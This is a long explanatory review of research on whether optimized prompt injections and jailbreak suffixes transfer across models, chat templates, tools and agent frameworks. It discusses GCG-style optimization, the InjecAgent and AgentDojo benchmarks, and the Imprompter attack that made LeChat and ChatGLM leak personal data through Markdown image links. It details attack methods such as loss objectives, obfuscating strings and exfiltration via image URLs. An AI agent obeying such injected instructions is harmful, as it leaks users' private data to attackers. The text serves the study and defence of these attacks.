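# How well prompt injections aimed at tool calls transfer between models, tools and agent frameworks

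## What changes when an injection meets a different agent

An AI agent combines a language model with software that can act, for example by sending email, reading a calendar or moving money. The model only reads and writes text. It can write a request to run a function, called a tool, and the software then carries out the request.

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will read during ordinary work, such as a web page or an incoming email, and hopes that the model follows them as if they came from the user. Greshake and colleagues described the attack in *Not What You've Signed Up For* (2023). An action-targeted injection aims at one particular tool call, such as a payment to the attacker's account.

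Some attackers write injections by hand. Others use a program to search for wording that works on one model, the source model. The agent they want to hijack may run on a different model, the target model, with different tools and inside different software. If the injections still work there, an attacker can develop them privately on a free model without touching the victim's system before the attack. Otherwise, the attacker has to do new work for each agent.

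### How a tool's output reaches the model

Qwen's *Function Calling*, a developers' guide to the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen language models, describes how a function call works. The application gives the model a list of functions with descriptions. The model chooses whether to use one and, if it does, outputs the function's name and arguments. The application then runs the function and returns the result to the model, which continues from there. Hugging Face's *Tool use*, part of the documentation of a library for running open models, states that the model only requests a call and that the developer is responsible for handling it.

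Each entry in the list of functions is a tool schema, which contains a name, a description and parameters. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, the application sends the tool definitions, the original prompt, the model's call and the tool's output back to the model together. So tool output, such as a weather report or the body of an email, is part of the same long input as the developer's rules and the user's request.

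A chat template, which is specific to each model, turns all these messages into a single sequence of tokens (word fragments and special symbols). Role markers in the sequence show whether each message comes from the system (the developer's standing instructions), the user, the assistant or a tool. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, point out that only these markers distinguish instructions from data, because no part of the architecture keeps the two apart. The same attention mechanism, which relates each token to the ones before it, processes both the developer's rules and a stranger's email.

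Developers train models to respect an order of authority, which *ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) gives, from highest to lowest, as system, user, assistant and tool output. But following this order is a learned response to certain tokens, and nothing in the model enforces it.

### One weather lookup in two formats

A model's function-calling format is the exact syntax it uses to write a tool call. The table shows a lookup of the current temperature in San Francisco, written first by the rules in Qwen's *Key Concepts* and then by those in Meta's *Llama 3.1*, the prompt-format page for one of Meta's open model families.

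| Part of the exchange | Qwen3 | Llama 3.1, JSON style |
|---|---|---|
| Place of the tool schema | System message, between a pair of tags | User message by default; the system message also works |
| The call | `{"name": "get_current_temperature", "arguments": {"location": "San Francisco, CA", "unit": "celsius"}}` | `{"name": "get_current_temperature", "parameters": {"location": "San Francisco, CA", "unit": "celsius"}}` |
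| Around the call | An opening and a closing tool-call tag, then a token that ends the turn | No tags, only a token that ends the turn |
| Start of each message | One special token, then the name of the role | The name of the role between two special tokens |
| The tool's result | Inside a user turn, between a pair of tool-response tags | A message with its own role, which Meta named "ipython" |

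The tool's name, argument names and argument values stay the same. One key inside the call changes from "arguments" to "parameters", and nearly everything around the call also changes.

The last row matters most for an attacker. Qwen treats tool results as special user messages, so an instruction hidden in a weather report sits inside a user turn, and only a pair of tags distinguishes it from text the user wrote. Llama 3.1 gives tool results a separate role. The documentation can't establish whether this difference makes Qwen models easier to hijack, because that depends on what each model learned in training.

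A single model family can also use several tool-call formats. Meta documents three ways to call tools with Llama 3.1, one of which uses Python syntax and no JSON. *Qwen Fixed Chat Templates*, a community page, pairs a newer Qwen model with a parser for XML-style calls and keeps the older parser for JSON. In OpenAI's format for its open gpt-oss models, a tool's result is a message with the function itself as its author. Formatting affects ordinary performance too. OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* warns that prompts in the wrong format lead, at minimum, to worse function calling.

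### What the attacker optimizes

Hofer and colleagues write the attacker's problem as a maximization. Let x_fixed be everything in the input that the attacker doesn't control, including the system prompt, the user's request and the tool definitions. Let x be the injected text, and let C be the function that places x inside the email or document and assembles the whole input. The attacker picks an output y* and looks for

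```
the x that maximizes  P_θ( y* | C(x_fixed, x) )
```

where P_θ is the probability under a model with weights θ. With white-box access, meaning access to weights and gradients, an attacker can use the gradient search that earlier researchers developed for text-targeted suffixes. With black-box access the attacker sees only the model's answers, and can have a second language model propose and revise wordings.

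The literal tool call is a brittle choice for y*, although it is the obvious one. A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole call is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If a call takes 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.95 given the ones before it, the whole call has a probability of about 0.36. If one token's probability drops to 0.01, as might happen when y* contains "arguments" but the model's training favours "parameters", the product falls below 0.004.

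The alternative is a sentence that announces the action, such as "I will delete all files in the directory". Hofer and colleagues mostly used such sentences, which did better than literal calls in their comparison on the small model Qwen3-4B. They may also transfer better because they contain no model-specific syntax. However, a model can announce an action and still fail to complete it. For example, it can say it will send an email and then get the address wrong or stop to ask a question.

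In both cases y* stands in for the action the attacker wants. For the attack to transfer, the injection has to lead the target model to take that action, but the model doesn't have to produce y* itself, because an equivalent call in its own syntax does the same harm.

A universal string is one x for many tasks. The attacker collects k cases, each with its own fixed context and desired output, and looks for

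```
the x that maximizes  Σ P_θ( y*_i | C(x_fixed_i, x) ),   summed over i = 1 … k
```

Hofer and colleagues argue that such strings can work on tasks outside the collection because x_fixed already contains the calling conventions and the state of the environment, so the string only has to steer the model into using them. This argument applies partly to new models, because a new model's input will also contain its own schemas and syntax. But the sum runs over tasks, with the same weights θ in every term, so the search doesn't select for strings that work on other weights unless the attacker adds more models to the sum.

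### Four things that can change

The formula helps identify what differs between two agents. If their model weights differ, θ differs, and so does the response to the same tokens.

A different chat template and tokenizer change C. The target's tokenizer splits the attacker's text by its own rules. Qwen's tokenizer splits "tokenization" into "token" and "ization", but another may split it elsewhere. A string of odd fragments that a search assembled token by token is more exposed to this than plain English. Even on the source model, converting tokens to text and back can change them, so Hofer and colleagues discarded every candidate that didn't come back unchanged. Passing this check with one tokenizer doesn't guarantee passing it with another. They also used only printable ASCII characters so that the string would get through JSON and YAML processing.

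Different tool schemas change x_fixed. An injection that names a particular email function may fail if the new agent's function has another name, though the model may work out which of its tools fits. An injection that only describes the goal always relies on the model to choose the tool.

The last factor is the agent framework, the software that supplies the tools, wraps their outputs and executes the calls. It affects C because it determines what surrounds the injected text. It also affects the outcome in ways the formula doesn't cover. A framework can fail to parse a call, refuse it or ask the user to confirm, so an attack can fail even when y* has a probability of 1.

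Researchers make different assumptions about how much an attacker knows about the agent. Hofer and colleagues assume full knowledge of its prompt templates, calling conventions and tool schemas, while Chang and colleagues assume the attacker can see neither the user's instruction nor the agent's internal prompts.

Most experiments that move an injection to a different agent change several things at once. Moving from a Qwen model to a GPT model changes the weights, the tokenizer, the template and the function-calling format, so a drop in success can't be attributed to any one of them. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024), for example, tested GPT-4 in two set-ups. In the first, GPT-4 followed a written prompt to lay out its thoughts and actions under fixed headings, and 23.6% of attacks succeeded. In the second, it used the function calling for which OpenAI had fine-tuned it, and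 6.6% succeeded. The difference may come from the format, the fine-tuning or the wording of the prompt. An experiment that isolates format would keep the weights fixed and vary only the template or the schema.

### Retention and the plain-instruction baseline

The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the attacker gets the intended result. Retention is the rate on the target model divided by the rate on the source model. It is the natural measure of transfer, and it misleads on its own, because some models will follow a planted request with no optimized text around it. The success rate of that bare request is the plain-instruction baseline. Some invented numbers show why it matters:

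| | Optimized injection | Plain instruction | Retention | Gain over plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 60% | 10% | – | 50 points |
| Target A | 30% | 28% | 50% | 2 points |
| Target B | 12% | 1% | 20% | 11 points |

The injection has much higher retention on target A than on target B, but the optimized string adds almost nothing on A, which follows injected instructions almost regardless of their wording. On target B the final rate is low, but the string accounts for almost all of it. The 30% figure is therefore the relevant one for target A's safety, and the last column shows whether optimized strings transfer.

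Baseline success rates vary substantially between environments. On Qwen3-4B, Hofer and colleagues found that a direct instruction, used as a control, succeeded in about 25% of cases in a simulated Slack workspace and 20% in a simulated bank, but almost never in office and travel settings. They also ran a second control that surrounded the request with random characters, which separates the effect of optimized text from the effect of adding any extra text.

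Adding text that makes an injection more successful against one model can make it less successful against another. Zhan and colleagues began every malicious request with the same emphatic order to disregard earlier instructions. This raised the success rate from 23.6% to 47.0% with GPT-4 in the prompted set-up, but lowered it from 11.4% to 3.4% with Claude 2.

Retention can also come out too low because its denominator, the success rate on the source model, is too high. This happens when a study carries over only the injections that worked on the source model. Some of those worked by luck and would succeed less often on a second run, even on the same model.

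### Two test beds

Much of the evidence on action-targeted injections comes from two benchmarks that measure different things. InjecAgent, by Zhan and colleagues, pairs each of 17 user requests with each of 62 attacker instructions, for 1,054 cases. The user's request always calls for a tool that fetches outside content, such as product reviews or shared notes. The benchmark assumes that the agent has already made that call correctly, and gives it the result with the attacker's instruction inside. For the 30 attacker instructions that do direct harm, such as unlocking a door, the attack succeeds if the agent's next action is to run the harmful tool. The other 32 aim to steal data, so the agent has to fetch the private data and then send it to the attacker. GPT-4 simulates the response of the tool that fetches the private data.

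The headline attack success rate in InjecAgent excludes invalid outputs, such as those that break the required format. This is defensible for comparing how well models resist injections, but it can overstate how well an injection transfers. Suppose a string built for one format makes 60 of 100 outputs from the target model invalid and succeeds in 20 of the remaining 40. The headline rate is 50%, although the attack succeeded in only 20% of trials. InjecAgent also reports the rate over all outputs, which is a safer measure of transfer.

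*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to a working agent. It simulates an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank, each with data that tools can read and alter. The first version has 97 user tasks, some of which take up to 18 tool calls, and 629 security cases that pair a user task with an attacker's goal. Injections go into marked places where outsiders could plausibly write, such as the body of an email. The agent has to reach the poisoned data on its own, and a fixed function then checks the state of the environment to determine whether the attacker's goal was achieved. Using a function instead of a language model as the judge avoids the risk that an injection fools the judge too. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models on AgentDojo and determined success from the final state together with the record of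 tool calls.

Under this stricter test, a low attack success rate on a weak model may reflect inability more than resistance. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and suggested that weaker ones often fail to complete the attacker's task even when they try to follow the injection. AgentDojo lets researchers partly account for this by giving the model the attacker's task as an ordinary user request and seeing whether it can do it.

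The choice of benchmark can reverse which of two models looks more vulnerable. Chang and colleagues tested plain-text injections with an attention-grabbing opening on InjecAgent and on three of AgentDojo's four environments. The injections succeeded against Llama 4 Maverick 50.1% of the time on InjecAgent and 1.0% on AgentDojo, while the rates for the large Qwen3 model were 8.5% and 17.5%. Part of the reason for Llama 4's low rate on AgentDojo is probably that it completed only 22.8% of the benchmark's ordinary tasks with no attack present.

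## Text-targeted suffixes and their record of transfer

Researchers measured how well optimized strings transfer between chatbots before trying the same with agents. With chatbots, the attacker is the user, who asks for something the model is trained to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon, and appends a string of odd-looking tokens. If this text-targeted suffix works, the model answers. Security researchers call any prompt that gets a model past its refusals a jailbreak.

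The reputation of text-targeted suffixes for transferring easily from open models to closed ones comes mainly from one experiment in 2023, and later work only partly supports it.

### How greedy coordinate gradient works

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the search that Hofer and colleagues later turned on agents. It starts from a target sentence, which consists of "Sure, here is" and a restatement of the harmful request. The search then looks for the suffix that makes this opening most probable:

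```
the x that minimizes  L(x) = −log P_θ( target sentence | request + x )
```

The attacker specifies only the start of the answer, because a model that has begun to agree usually goes on to do what it agreed to. "Sure" alone would be a poor target, since a suffix could produce it by changing the subject and asking for a joke. Repeating the request in the target sentence keeps the model on topic.

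Finding x is hard because a suffix is made of whole tokens and can't change by small amounts. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 640,000 ways to change one token of a 20-token suffix, and running the model on all of them at every step would take far too long. GCG uses gradients to pick out the promising ones. It represents each token as a vector with one entry per vocabulary item, 1 for the token itself and 0 for all others. The gradient of L with respect to this vector also has one entry per vocabulary item. The estimated change in L from swapping in token v is the gradient's entry for v minus its entry for the current token. The current token's entry is the same for every candidate at that position, so GCG can rank those candidates by their own entries alone.

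These estimates are often wrong because they assume a small change, and swapping a token is a large one. GCG therefore uses them only to shortlist 256 tokens for each of the 20 positions, or 5,120 possible swaps. It draws 512 of these at random, runs the model on each resulting string and computes the true loss. It then greedily picks the string with the lowest loss as the starting point for the next step. Zou and colleagues ran 500 steps, or 256,000 trial strings.

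To find a universal suffix, GCG adds up the losses and gradients for several requests. It starts with one request and brings in another only when the current suffix works on all the earlier ones. The attacker can add more source models to the sum in the same way, but the models must share a tokenizer, because gradients can only be added if each entry stands for the same token in all of them.

### The transfer experiment of 2023

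Zou and colleagues optimized two suffixes on two sizes of the open chatbot Vicuna (7B and 13B), and a third on those models plus two sizes of another open chatbot, Guanaco. Each search used 25 harmful requests. They then tested the suffixes on five closed models with 388 other requests, and counted a success when the model made a reasonable attempt to comply.

| What the closed model received | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
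|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| The Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| At least one of four suffixes works | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The fourth suffix in the last row is the other three joined together. The plain requests almost always failed, so nearly all of the success came from the optimized text, which nobody had tuned on the targets.

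By the count most favorable to the attacker, which allows four attempts per request, the attack worked on GPT-3.5 about 40 times as often as on Claude 2. For PaLM 2, the researchers also checked eight answers to each attempt. No single suffix optimized directly by the search reached a 50% success rate on any of the five models.

Zou and colleagues suggested that the rate was high on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, which made it a partial copy of the target. Attacks on computer vision models were already known to transfer better between a model and such a copy than between unrelated models. Claude may have looked more robust than it was, because its chat interface seemed to filter some requests before they reached the model.

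Changes that helped on one target often hurt on another. Adding Guanaco to the search raised the success rate on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6% but lowered it on GPT-4. The joined-up suffix reached 79.6% on GPT-3.5 but only 24.2% on GPT-4, which tended to ask what the user meant. Longer searches could also reduce transfer. In the run on four source models, transfer improved during the first half and then declined while the loss on those models kept falling slowly, a sign that the suffix was overfitting to them.

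### Where transfer failed

*Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade and colleagues, 2024) disputes the general claim. It found that suffixes, which it calls triggers, transferred inconsistently among 13 open models. The results depended heavily on the models' safety training. Models fine-tuned on example answers were highly susceptible, and most triggers optimized on them also worked on new kinds of unsafe request. Models trained by preference optimization, in which the developer rewards the better of several answers, were extremely hard to jailbreak, even with triggers optimized directly on them.

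The finding about direct attacks doesn't hold for every model tuned on human preferences. Meta tuned Llama 2 Chat this way, and Zou and colleagues still found a single suffix that worked on 84% of held-out requests to its 7B version. They measured that rate on the same model they used to optimize the suffix, so it doesn't contradict the finding that transfer is patchy.

Later transfer rates on closed models are also lower than the 2023 figures. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) lists GCG's rates as 53.5% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 19.5% on GPT-4 Turbo and 12.5% on Gemini Pro. Part of the drop may come from stricter scoring, since the paper's test requires the whole answer to be harmful and relevant. The target models were also newer versions. An improved version of GCG also has limited transfer to stronger closed models, according to *SoK* (2026),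 a survey of jailbreak attacks.

### Garbled prompts that kept their meaning

The evidence looks different when the request is harmless. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, took 100 ordinary instructions, such as a request for two ways to aerate soil, and searched for garbled prompts that would have the same effect. For each instruction they collected 100 answers d₁ to d₁₀₀ from Vicuna-7B and used GCG to find

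```
the prompt p that maximizes  Σ log P_θ( d_i | p ),   summed over the 100 answers
```

The resulting prompts mixed word fragments, several alphabets and stray symbols. Melamed and colleagues called them "evil twins" of the original instructions. By their measure, these prompts matched the originals' effect more closely than GPT-4's readable guesses at the original wording did.

They then gave the twins to other models and had GPT-4 rate on a three-point scale whether each response answered the original instruction. On Vicuna-7B, 71 of the 100 twins got the top rating. The count was 75 on Gemini Pro, 63 on GPT-3.5, 62 on GPT-4, 54 on Claude 3 Sonnet and 36 on Claude 3 Haiku. The GPT-4 count was therefore about 87% of the Vicuna-7B count, and even the Haiku count was about half of it.

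Many twins weren't complete gibberish, which is one reason to be careful. The twin of the soil instruction still contained "aerate soil", and others kept "stars" or "data model for a driver". The search had started from GPT-4's readable guess, which would explain why some of it survived. A capable model can often work out what someone wants from two or three content words. Testing those words alone would show how much the rest contributed. The odd tokens did seem to matter on the models where the researchers tested this, since replacing random tokens damaged the twins more than it damaged ordinary prompts.

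Transfer also depended on direction. Within Pythia, a family of open models that differ only in size, prompts optimized on large models worked well on small ones, but transfer from small models to large ones was weaker. This puts an attacker who can search only on a small model at a disadvantage.

These results fit an earlier hypothesis from *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) that a model processes a garbled trigger much as it would meaningful text. In the paper's experiment, the model's internal representation of the trigger was close to those of the text it was meant to elicit and of unseen sentences with a similar meaning. If the hypothesis is right, a garbled string should transfer to the extent that the target model attaches the same meaning to it.

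### What predicts transfer

*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) tested whether the same jailbreaks work on similar models. The study ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. The prompts covered 33 strategies, including role-play and translation, so the results aren't specific to suffixes.

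To measure similarity, the researchers took 10,000 harmless prompts and found the 100 nearest neighbours of each one in each model's internal representations. Two models are similar if the same prompts are neighbours in both. For each of the 380 ordered pairs, the researchers then tested how well a jailbreak's strength on the source model predicted its success on the target. The prediction was never poor for highly similar models. Results varied for dissimilar pairs, but some still showed good transfer, so similarity seems sufficient for good transfer but not necessary.

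Angell and colleagues also tried to make models more similar by training one to imitate another's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. For example, they trained Qwen 2.5 7B to imitate Llama 3.1 8B. Jailbreaks built on the imitator then worked better on the imitated model, although the training had included none of that model's answers to harmful requests. This supports the explanation that Zou and colleagues gave for GPT-3.5. It also gives an attacker a way to improve transfer to a closed model, though the attacker must first send that model many innocent-looking queries.

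Fine-tuned versions of one public model start out similar. *One Leak Away* (2025) used the internal representations of Llama 2 7B Chat to predict whether a jailbreak would work on a model derived from it that was not used to train the predictor. Accuracy was around 75% or higher with representations from about the 15th layer onward.

Another line of work looks at refusal itself. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, used GCG to make 10,000 suffixes for each of four open models. They relied on an earlier discovery that a model's tendency to refuse corresponds roughly to one direction among its activations, the numbers it computes internally at a given layer. With a(·) for the activations at the end of a prompt, the definitions are

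```
v    = mean a(harmful prompts) − mean a(harmless prompts)
push = ⟨ a(request), v ⟩ − ⟨ a(request + suffix), v ⟩
```

The push measures how far a suffix moves the model away from refusing. Suffixes with a strong push transferred more often, and requests that initially activated the refusal direction only weakly were easier to jailbreak. Similarity in meaning between two requests predicted very little about transfer. Most of the analysis concerns transfer between requests on a single model. In a comparison of two models, suffixes from Llama 3.2, which was harder to jailbreak, worked better on Qwen 2.5 than Qwen's suffixes worked on Llama.

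Differences between tokenizers may also limit transfer, and GCG can't easily optimize a suffix across models with different tokenizers. Nurlanov and colleagues avoid this problem with RAILS, a method that needs only the models' output probabilities, not their gradients. At each step, RAILS makes 1,024 random token swaps, converts each resulting suffix back to text, tokenizes that text separately for each source model, and keeps the suffix with the lowest combined loss.

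RAILS also keeps a record of earlier candidates. After the search, the attacker tests 100 of them on the source models and sends the target up to 20 that worked. The table gives the share of requests on which the attack succeeded, by source models.

| Source models | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 only | 68.3% | 14.6% | 31.7% |
| Llama 2 and Vicuna | 70.7% | 12.2% | 34.1% |
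| Llama 2 and Qwen | 78.0% | 14.6% | 46.3% |
| Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen | 82.9% | 12.2% | 51.2% |
| Llama 3, Vicuna and Qwen | 61.0% | 22.0% | 41.5% |

Nurlanov and colleagues report main results of 82.9%, 22.0% and 51.2%, but no single set of source models achieved all three. To match them, an attacker would have to know which set suits each target. The percentages are all multiples of 1/41, which suggests a test set of 41 requests. If so, the rise on GPT-4 Turbo from 12.2% to 22.0% is from five successes to nine. All three targets are versions from 2023 or 2024, so the rates are a poor guide to the closed models of 2026.

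The researchers conclude that searching across tokenizers is the main reason suffixes transfer, but their results leave this uncertain. Replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3 changed the weights and the safety training as well as the tokenizer. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 share a vocabulary, and Llama 3's contains all of it, yet the replacement raised the rate on GPT-4 Turbo and lowered it on GPT-3.5 Turbo, so a better tokenizer match can't explain both changes. Searching over several models also made suffixes only slightly more stable. On average, 84.0% of a suffix's tokens stayed the same under another model's tokenizer, compared with 81.1% for suffixes from one model.

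Suffix length had a clearer effect. Suffixes of 40 to 60 tokens worked best on Llama 2, the model used for the search, but those of 5 to 20 tokens transferred better. This suggests overfitting, as does the decline that Zou and colleagues saw in long searches.

### Compliance and exact action

A suffix meant to elicit compliance can succeed in many ways. The harmful request is already in the prompt in plain language, so the suffix only has to stop the model from refusing, and any serious attempt at an answer counts. Zou and colleagues chose their target sentence partly because a fixed answer would have been only one of many acceptable ones, and perhaps one that the model was unlikely to write.

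This freedom leaves the attacker little control over the model's response. *AdvPrefix* (Zhu, Amos and colleagues, 2024) criticizes the "Sure, here is" target because it often leads to incomplete answers. In one example from Nurlanov and colleagues, Llama 2 begins with "Sure" and then refuses in the same sentence.

An action-targeted injection leaves much less room. The model has to call a tool that does what the attacker wants, and an email to a slightly wrong address is worthless. Suppose a target model follows a transferred injection half of the time, picks a suitable tool in 80% of those cases and gets every argument right in 90% of the rest. The attack then succeeds 36% of the time, although a test of mere compliance would have recorded 50%. (The numbers are invented.)

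How much harder it is to force an exact output depends on the search method. Zou and colleagues also tried to make models output particular harmful strings, 16 tokens long on average, and accepted only a perfect match. On Vicuna-7B, GCG succeeded for 88% of strings, compared with 99% of requests where any compliant answer counted. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the rates were 57% and 56%. Requiring an exact match therefore made little difference to GCG, a strong search with full access to the weights. It made a large difference to AutoPrompt, an older method that tries swaps at only one position per step. AutoPrompt's rates were 25% for exact strings and 95% for requests on Vicuna, and 3% and 45% on Llama 2.

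Transfer is probably closer to the AutoPrompt case, because the search doesn't use the target's weights and the string fits them only approximately. This is an inference, since Zou and colleagues tested the exact strings only on the models they had optimized them for.

An attacker can avoid part of the difficulty by giving the email address in plain text, which any current model can easily copy. The optimized tokens then only have to get the model to act. In the exact-match test, they made up the entire prompt, so they had to encode everything the model was to write. With the address supplied, the task is closer to getting the model to comply, though the model still has to find the right tool.

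Injections may also transfer better than suffixes because the tool calls they request need not look harmful. A suffix has to overcome the refusal training that a harmful request sets off on every new model, whereas sending an email or reading a calendar is routine for an agent. Such a request should only weakly activate the refusal direction, as Ball and colleagues measured it, and they found weakly activating requests easier to jailbreak. The evil twins, which asked for harmless things, also transferred more evenly across companies' models than the harmful suffixes of 2023 did.

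The plain-instruction baselines also suggest that attacks on agents start from a higher success rate. GPT-4's baseline was 8.0% in the 2023 experiment and 23.6% in InjecAgent's prompted set-up, though the two tests differ in too many ways for a precise comparison.

However, high transfer between chatbots doesn't guarantee high transfer between agents. The evil twins and the harmful suffixes all arrived in the user's turn, where instructions normally appear. An injection arrives in a tool's output, and developers train models not to follow instructions found there. A string that suppresses refusal may do nothing to overcome that training.

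## Imprompter, from open weights to LeChat and ChatGLM

*Imprompter* (Fu et al., October 2024) reported that strings optimized on open models could make two commercial assistants leak parts of a user's conversation. The assistants were LeChat, from the French company Mistral, and ChatGLM, a Chinese product built on the GLM models. This was an early demonstration that optimized text could make a working product misuse a tool.

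The researchers entered the strings as chat messages, as an unsuspecting user might after copying a prompt from a website. They count this as prompt injection because the user means no harm. But because the strings were in the user's turn, as in the chatbot experiments, the results don't show whether they would work if they arrived in a tool's output.

### What the strings had to do

Fu and colleagues built strings for two attacks. In the keyword attack, the model picks informative words out of the conversation and writes them into a web address on the attacker's server. When the assistant opens the address, the server receives the words. The personal-data attack does the same with details such as names, phone numbers and passport numbers, plus some context about the user's situation.

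The desired output therefore differs from one conversation to the next. For N training conversations c_j, each with its own desired call y_j, the search looks for

```
the x that minimizes  −(1/N) Σ [ log P_θ( y_j | c_j, x ) + λ · log P_θ( y_syn | c_j, x ) ]
```

where y_syn is the opening that all the desired calls share, such as the tool's name and the start of the address. The first term already includes the log-probability of this opening, so the second makes the opening count 1 + λ times. A wrong character there ruins the whole call, while a mistake further on may cost the attacker only one word. The researchers set λ to 1 for the Mistral and Llama strings. They set it to 0 for GLM-4's browser tool and still got high success rates, so the extra weight wasn't always necessary.

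The search used a version of GCG. Earlier attacks started from a row of exclamation marks, but that made it almost impossible to find a working string here, so Fu and colleagues started from a plain instruction padded with punctuation. To disguise the result, they could forbid English words, which pushed the search towards other scripts and symbols. If a string was still too readable, they could also replace its revealing words with punctuation and search again.

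Imprompter always excluded the model's special tokens from its adversarial strings, because these tokens could cause unexpected behaviour in a product. The strings therefore contained no role markers and didn't work by imitating a chat template, although the search for them ran inside the source model's own template.

For the keyword attack, the researchers optimized on 100 logged ChatGPT conversations and tested on 100 others, three times each. For the personal-data attack, they used 49 real conversations about jobs, visas and other applications, 24 for optimization and 25 for testing.

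### How close the open models were to the products

Fu and colleagues looked for products that had a general way to open web addresses and a related open-weight model that fit on their hardware. Meta's assistant didn't qualify because its software removed any address the model generated. They built their own agent on Llama 3.1 instead, so the Llama results involve no transfer to a product.

| | LeChat | ChatGLM | Researchers' Llama agent |
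|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | Mistral Nemo, 12B | GLM-4-9B | Llama 3.1 70B |
| Model behind the target | Offered as Nemo; exact weights unknown | Unknown, possibly much larger | The source model itself |
| Formats tested on the open model | Markdown image | Markdown image and native browser call | Native browser call |
| Format tested on the product | Markdown image | Markdown image | No product |

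The paper doesn't describe either product's system prompt or specify whether its chat template matched the open model's. A string that worked on LeChat therefore transferred to a system with unknown instructions and software, but probably with weights close to the open model's. On ChatGLM, the weights may have differed substantially as well.

### Results on the two products

The table compares each open model with its product in the personal-data attack, with the open model's rate before each arrow and the product's rate after it. A valid call contains the exact syntax needed to send data out. Precision is the share of leaked terms that were personal data, and recall is the share of the conversation's personal data that leaked. Both measures cover only valid calls.

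| Product and text entered | Valid calls | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeChat, optimized string | 100% → 100% | 79.8% → 70.4% | 47.0% → 41.2% |
| LeChat, plain instruction | 40.0% → 44.0% | 85.4% → 80.2% | 51.0% → 48.2% |
| ChatGLM, optimized string A | 92.0% → 96.0% | 48.1% → 0.0% | 22.0% → 0.0% |
| ChatGLM, optimized string B | 90.1% → 92.0% | 39.3% → 34.7% | 16.8% → 63.0% |
| ChatGLM, plain instruction | 52.0% → 40.0% | 71.7% → 89.1% | 61.0% → 48.1% |

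The optimized strings produced valid calls at least as often on the products as on the open-weight models. They also stayed more than 50 points ahead of the plain instruction on both products, so the assistants weren't simply following any request they received. However, each product test covered only 25 conversations, each tried once. Even 25 successes out of 25 are compatible with a true success rate of about 89%.

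The abstract of *Imprompter* gives a success rate of "nearly 80%" in an end-to-end test on LeChat, which doesn't match the detailed results. LeChat wrote a valid image in every test conversation, and 70.4% of the terms it leaked were personal data (the precision). The closest figure is the 79.8% precision on the open Mistral model, but precision isn't an attack success rate. It also understates the attack, because it counts useful context as an error. If the model leaks a name, a phone number and the fact that the user is applying for a visa, its precision is two thirds.

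Multiplying recall by the share of valid calls gives a rough measure of how much personal data leaks per attempt. By this measure, the LeChat string leaked 47% of the personal data on the open model and 41% on LeChat, so 88% of the leakage carried over. The test conversations contained 7.4 personal details on average, so about three leaked per attempt. The plain instruction leaked about 20% on the open model and 21% on LeChat. Some of the string's small drop may be due to chance, since the researchers chose their best strings on the same 25 conversations.

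By the same measure, string A fell from 20% on the open model to 0% on ChatGLM, while string B rose from 15% to 58%. The plain instruction fell from 32% to 19%. Fu and colleagues found that string A made ChatGLM send a single term from the string itself. They suspect that ChatGLM ran a much larger and substantially different model from the one they had optimized on.

If so, the ChatGLM results show what can happen when the weights change but the format stays the same. Both strings still produced the right kind of call almost every time, but the contents of the call changed completely. String A stole nothing, yet a test that counted only tool calls would have given it a 96% success rate.

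The attack strings also produced valid calls in other kinds of conversation. The LeChat string came from a search on applications full of personal details, but it produced a valid image in 90% of tests on general conversations. When attacks on the products failed, the model usually listed the keywords as ordinary text, and occasionally it wrote the correct call inside a code block.

### Why the Markdown image mattered

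Markdown is a simple way to format text with punctuation. A Markdown image is written as an exclamation mark, a label in square brackets and a web address in parentheses. When the chat interface fetches the image to display it, it sends the attacker's server any words the model has put in the address. The software developer Simon Willison notes in his collection of posts, *12 items tagged “markdown-exfiltration”*, that the attack applies to chatbots that hold private information and can render such images.

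Fu and colleagues treat image rendering as a tool, although it needs no tool schema or function-calling format. The model writes ordinary formatting, and the interface renders the image. An attacker can therefore target the same output from Mistral's model and GLM-4, even though the two companies' function calls differ.

The native tool calls in the experiment had no common format. GLM-4's browser call resembled a Python function with an address in parentheses. The Llama agent's call was a tag naming the browse function, with the address in a quoted field. If a string made another company's model reproduce either call exactly, that model's software probably wouldn't recognize the call.

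On the open models, the search coped with both kinds of output. These are the shares of valid calls in the keyword attack, with two figures where the paper gives results for two strings:

| Open model and format | Optimized strings | Plain instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo, Markdown image | 90.0% and 89.7% | 86.0% |
| GLM-4, Markdown image | 89.6% and 84.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM-4, browser call, words in the address path | 87.0% | 63.6% |
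| GLM-4, browser call, words as a search query | 92.4% | 32.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, browser call | 79.0% and 81.6% | 72.3% |

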